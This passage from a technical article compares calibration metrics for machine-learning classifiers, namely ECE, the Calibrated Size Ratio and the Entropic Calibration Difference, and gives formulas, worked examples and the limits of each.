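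Much of that cut comes from caution, which a stricter threshold would also provide. At a threshold of 0.3, isotonic regression leaves 3.2% wrong but certain and 52.3% right and certain. The new method still looks better because it makes fewer confident errors and nearly as many useful predictions, but its advantage is much smaller than 65%.

The method's weak point is how it sorts predictions into trusted and doubtful. It marked 47% of these images as doubtful, although the network classified 62% of them correctly. With another network on CIFAR-10, it marked only 2% as doubtful and hardly reduced confident errors (2.6% versus 2.8%). It also bases certainty on the entropy of averaged probabilities, so it does not distinguish doubtful images that are ambiguous from those that are unfamiliar.

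### Two measures of overconfidence

ECE gives a gap of 0.05 the same weight at any confidence. But a model that claims 0.55 and achieves 0.50 is wrong slightly more often than stated, while one that claims 0.99 and achieves 0.94 is wrong six times as often. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, therefore divide by the error rate that the model claims. Their *Calibrated Size Ratio* is

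$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

where cᵢ is the confidence of prediction i and N is the number of predictions. If a model is calibrated, a share 1 − c of its predictions at confidence c are wrong and each adds 1/(1 − c), so the expected total is 1. A CSR of 10 means that a calibrated model would need ten times as many predictions to produce these errors by chance.

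The *Entropic Calibration Difference* of Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, is the model's log loss minus the log loss it should expect if its own probabilities were true. For yes-or-no problems, with p for the stated probability of a positive label and y for the label, it is

$$\text{ECD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)\,\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

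This score is the average of (c − a) log(c/(1 − c)) over predictions with confidence c and accuracy a. It is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. A single confident error can score arbitrarily high, but no single prediction can score below about −0.28.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that whenever a model makes at least one error, some assignment of confidences keeps ECE below 1/N while CSR exceeds any chosen number. Take 1,000 predictions with a single error, all at the same confidence:

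| Confidence | ECE | CSR | ECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.999999 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.014 |
| 0.999999999 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.021 |

ECE can't rise above 0.001 here, because confidence can't exceed 1. ECD also has no upper limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of the claimed odds.

Whether this overconfidence matters depends on the decision. Suppose acting on a wrong prediction is K times as bad as asking for a review. Someone who believes the confidence of 0.999999 will act without review as long as K is below a million. But if the true error rate is one in 1,000, they should ask for a review once K exceeds 1,000. The difference wouldn't change the decision for most medical tests, but it could for a system that can cause a disaster.

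Martin-Maroto and colleagues found that isotonic regression often made CSR much worse in tests on 15 datasets. CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 on ten datasets after isotonic regression, compared with two before recalibration and none after Platt scaling. If every held-out prediction above some score was right, isotonic regression assigns those scores a confidence of exactly 1. A single later error at that confidence makes CSR infinite unless the software caps the confidence. The average CSR of about 326,000 for isotonic regression probably reflects errors made with near-certain confidence more than typical behaviour.

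CSR is also noisy at very high confidence, where it is meant to be most useful. The "risk probability" derived from it assumes a normal distribution. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.9999. It has about a 10% chance of making at least one error, and a single error raises CSR to 10 and the risk probability to 99.8%. The normal approximation needs far more data at such confidences.

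Sumler and colleagues tested their measure, ECD, on three pretrained models. A detector of hate speech in Portuguese had an ECE of only 0.077 but an ECD of 0.48. Among sentences it gave a probability above 0.9, the share that were hate speech was 30 percentage points lower than predicted. The other two models had ECDs of 0.16 and 0.06. ECE ranked the three models in the same order, so in this small test ECD changed how serious the problem looked but not which model was best.

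Neither measure can replace ECE, because both let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. If half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and are always right, CSR is exactly 1 while ECE is 0.25. A model that always gives 0.5 has an ECD of zero regardless of its accuracy.

CSR and ECD also miss epistemic uncertainty, for the same reason as ECE. When a model or an ensemble's average gives every X-ray 0.5, CSR is 1 and ECD is 0 for both piles, no matter how widely the ensemble members' predictions are spread.

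Both measures react to overconfidence on labeled noisy inputs. If confidence stays at 0.95 while accuracy falls to 0.60, CSR rises from 1 to 8 and ECD from 0 to 1.03. But they do not measure prediction shift. For the model whose confidences swap between 0.9 and 0.6 under noise, CSR stays at 1 and ECD at 0 because its predictions are calibrated before and after the swap.
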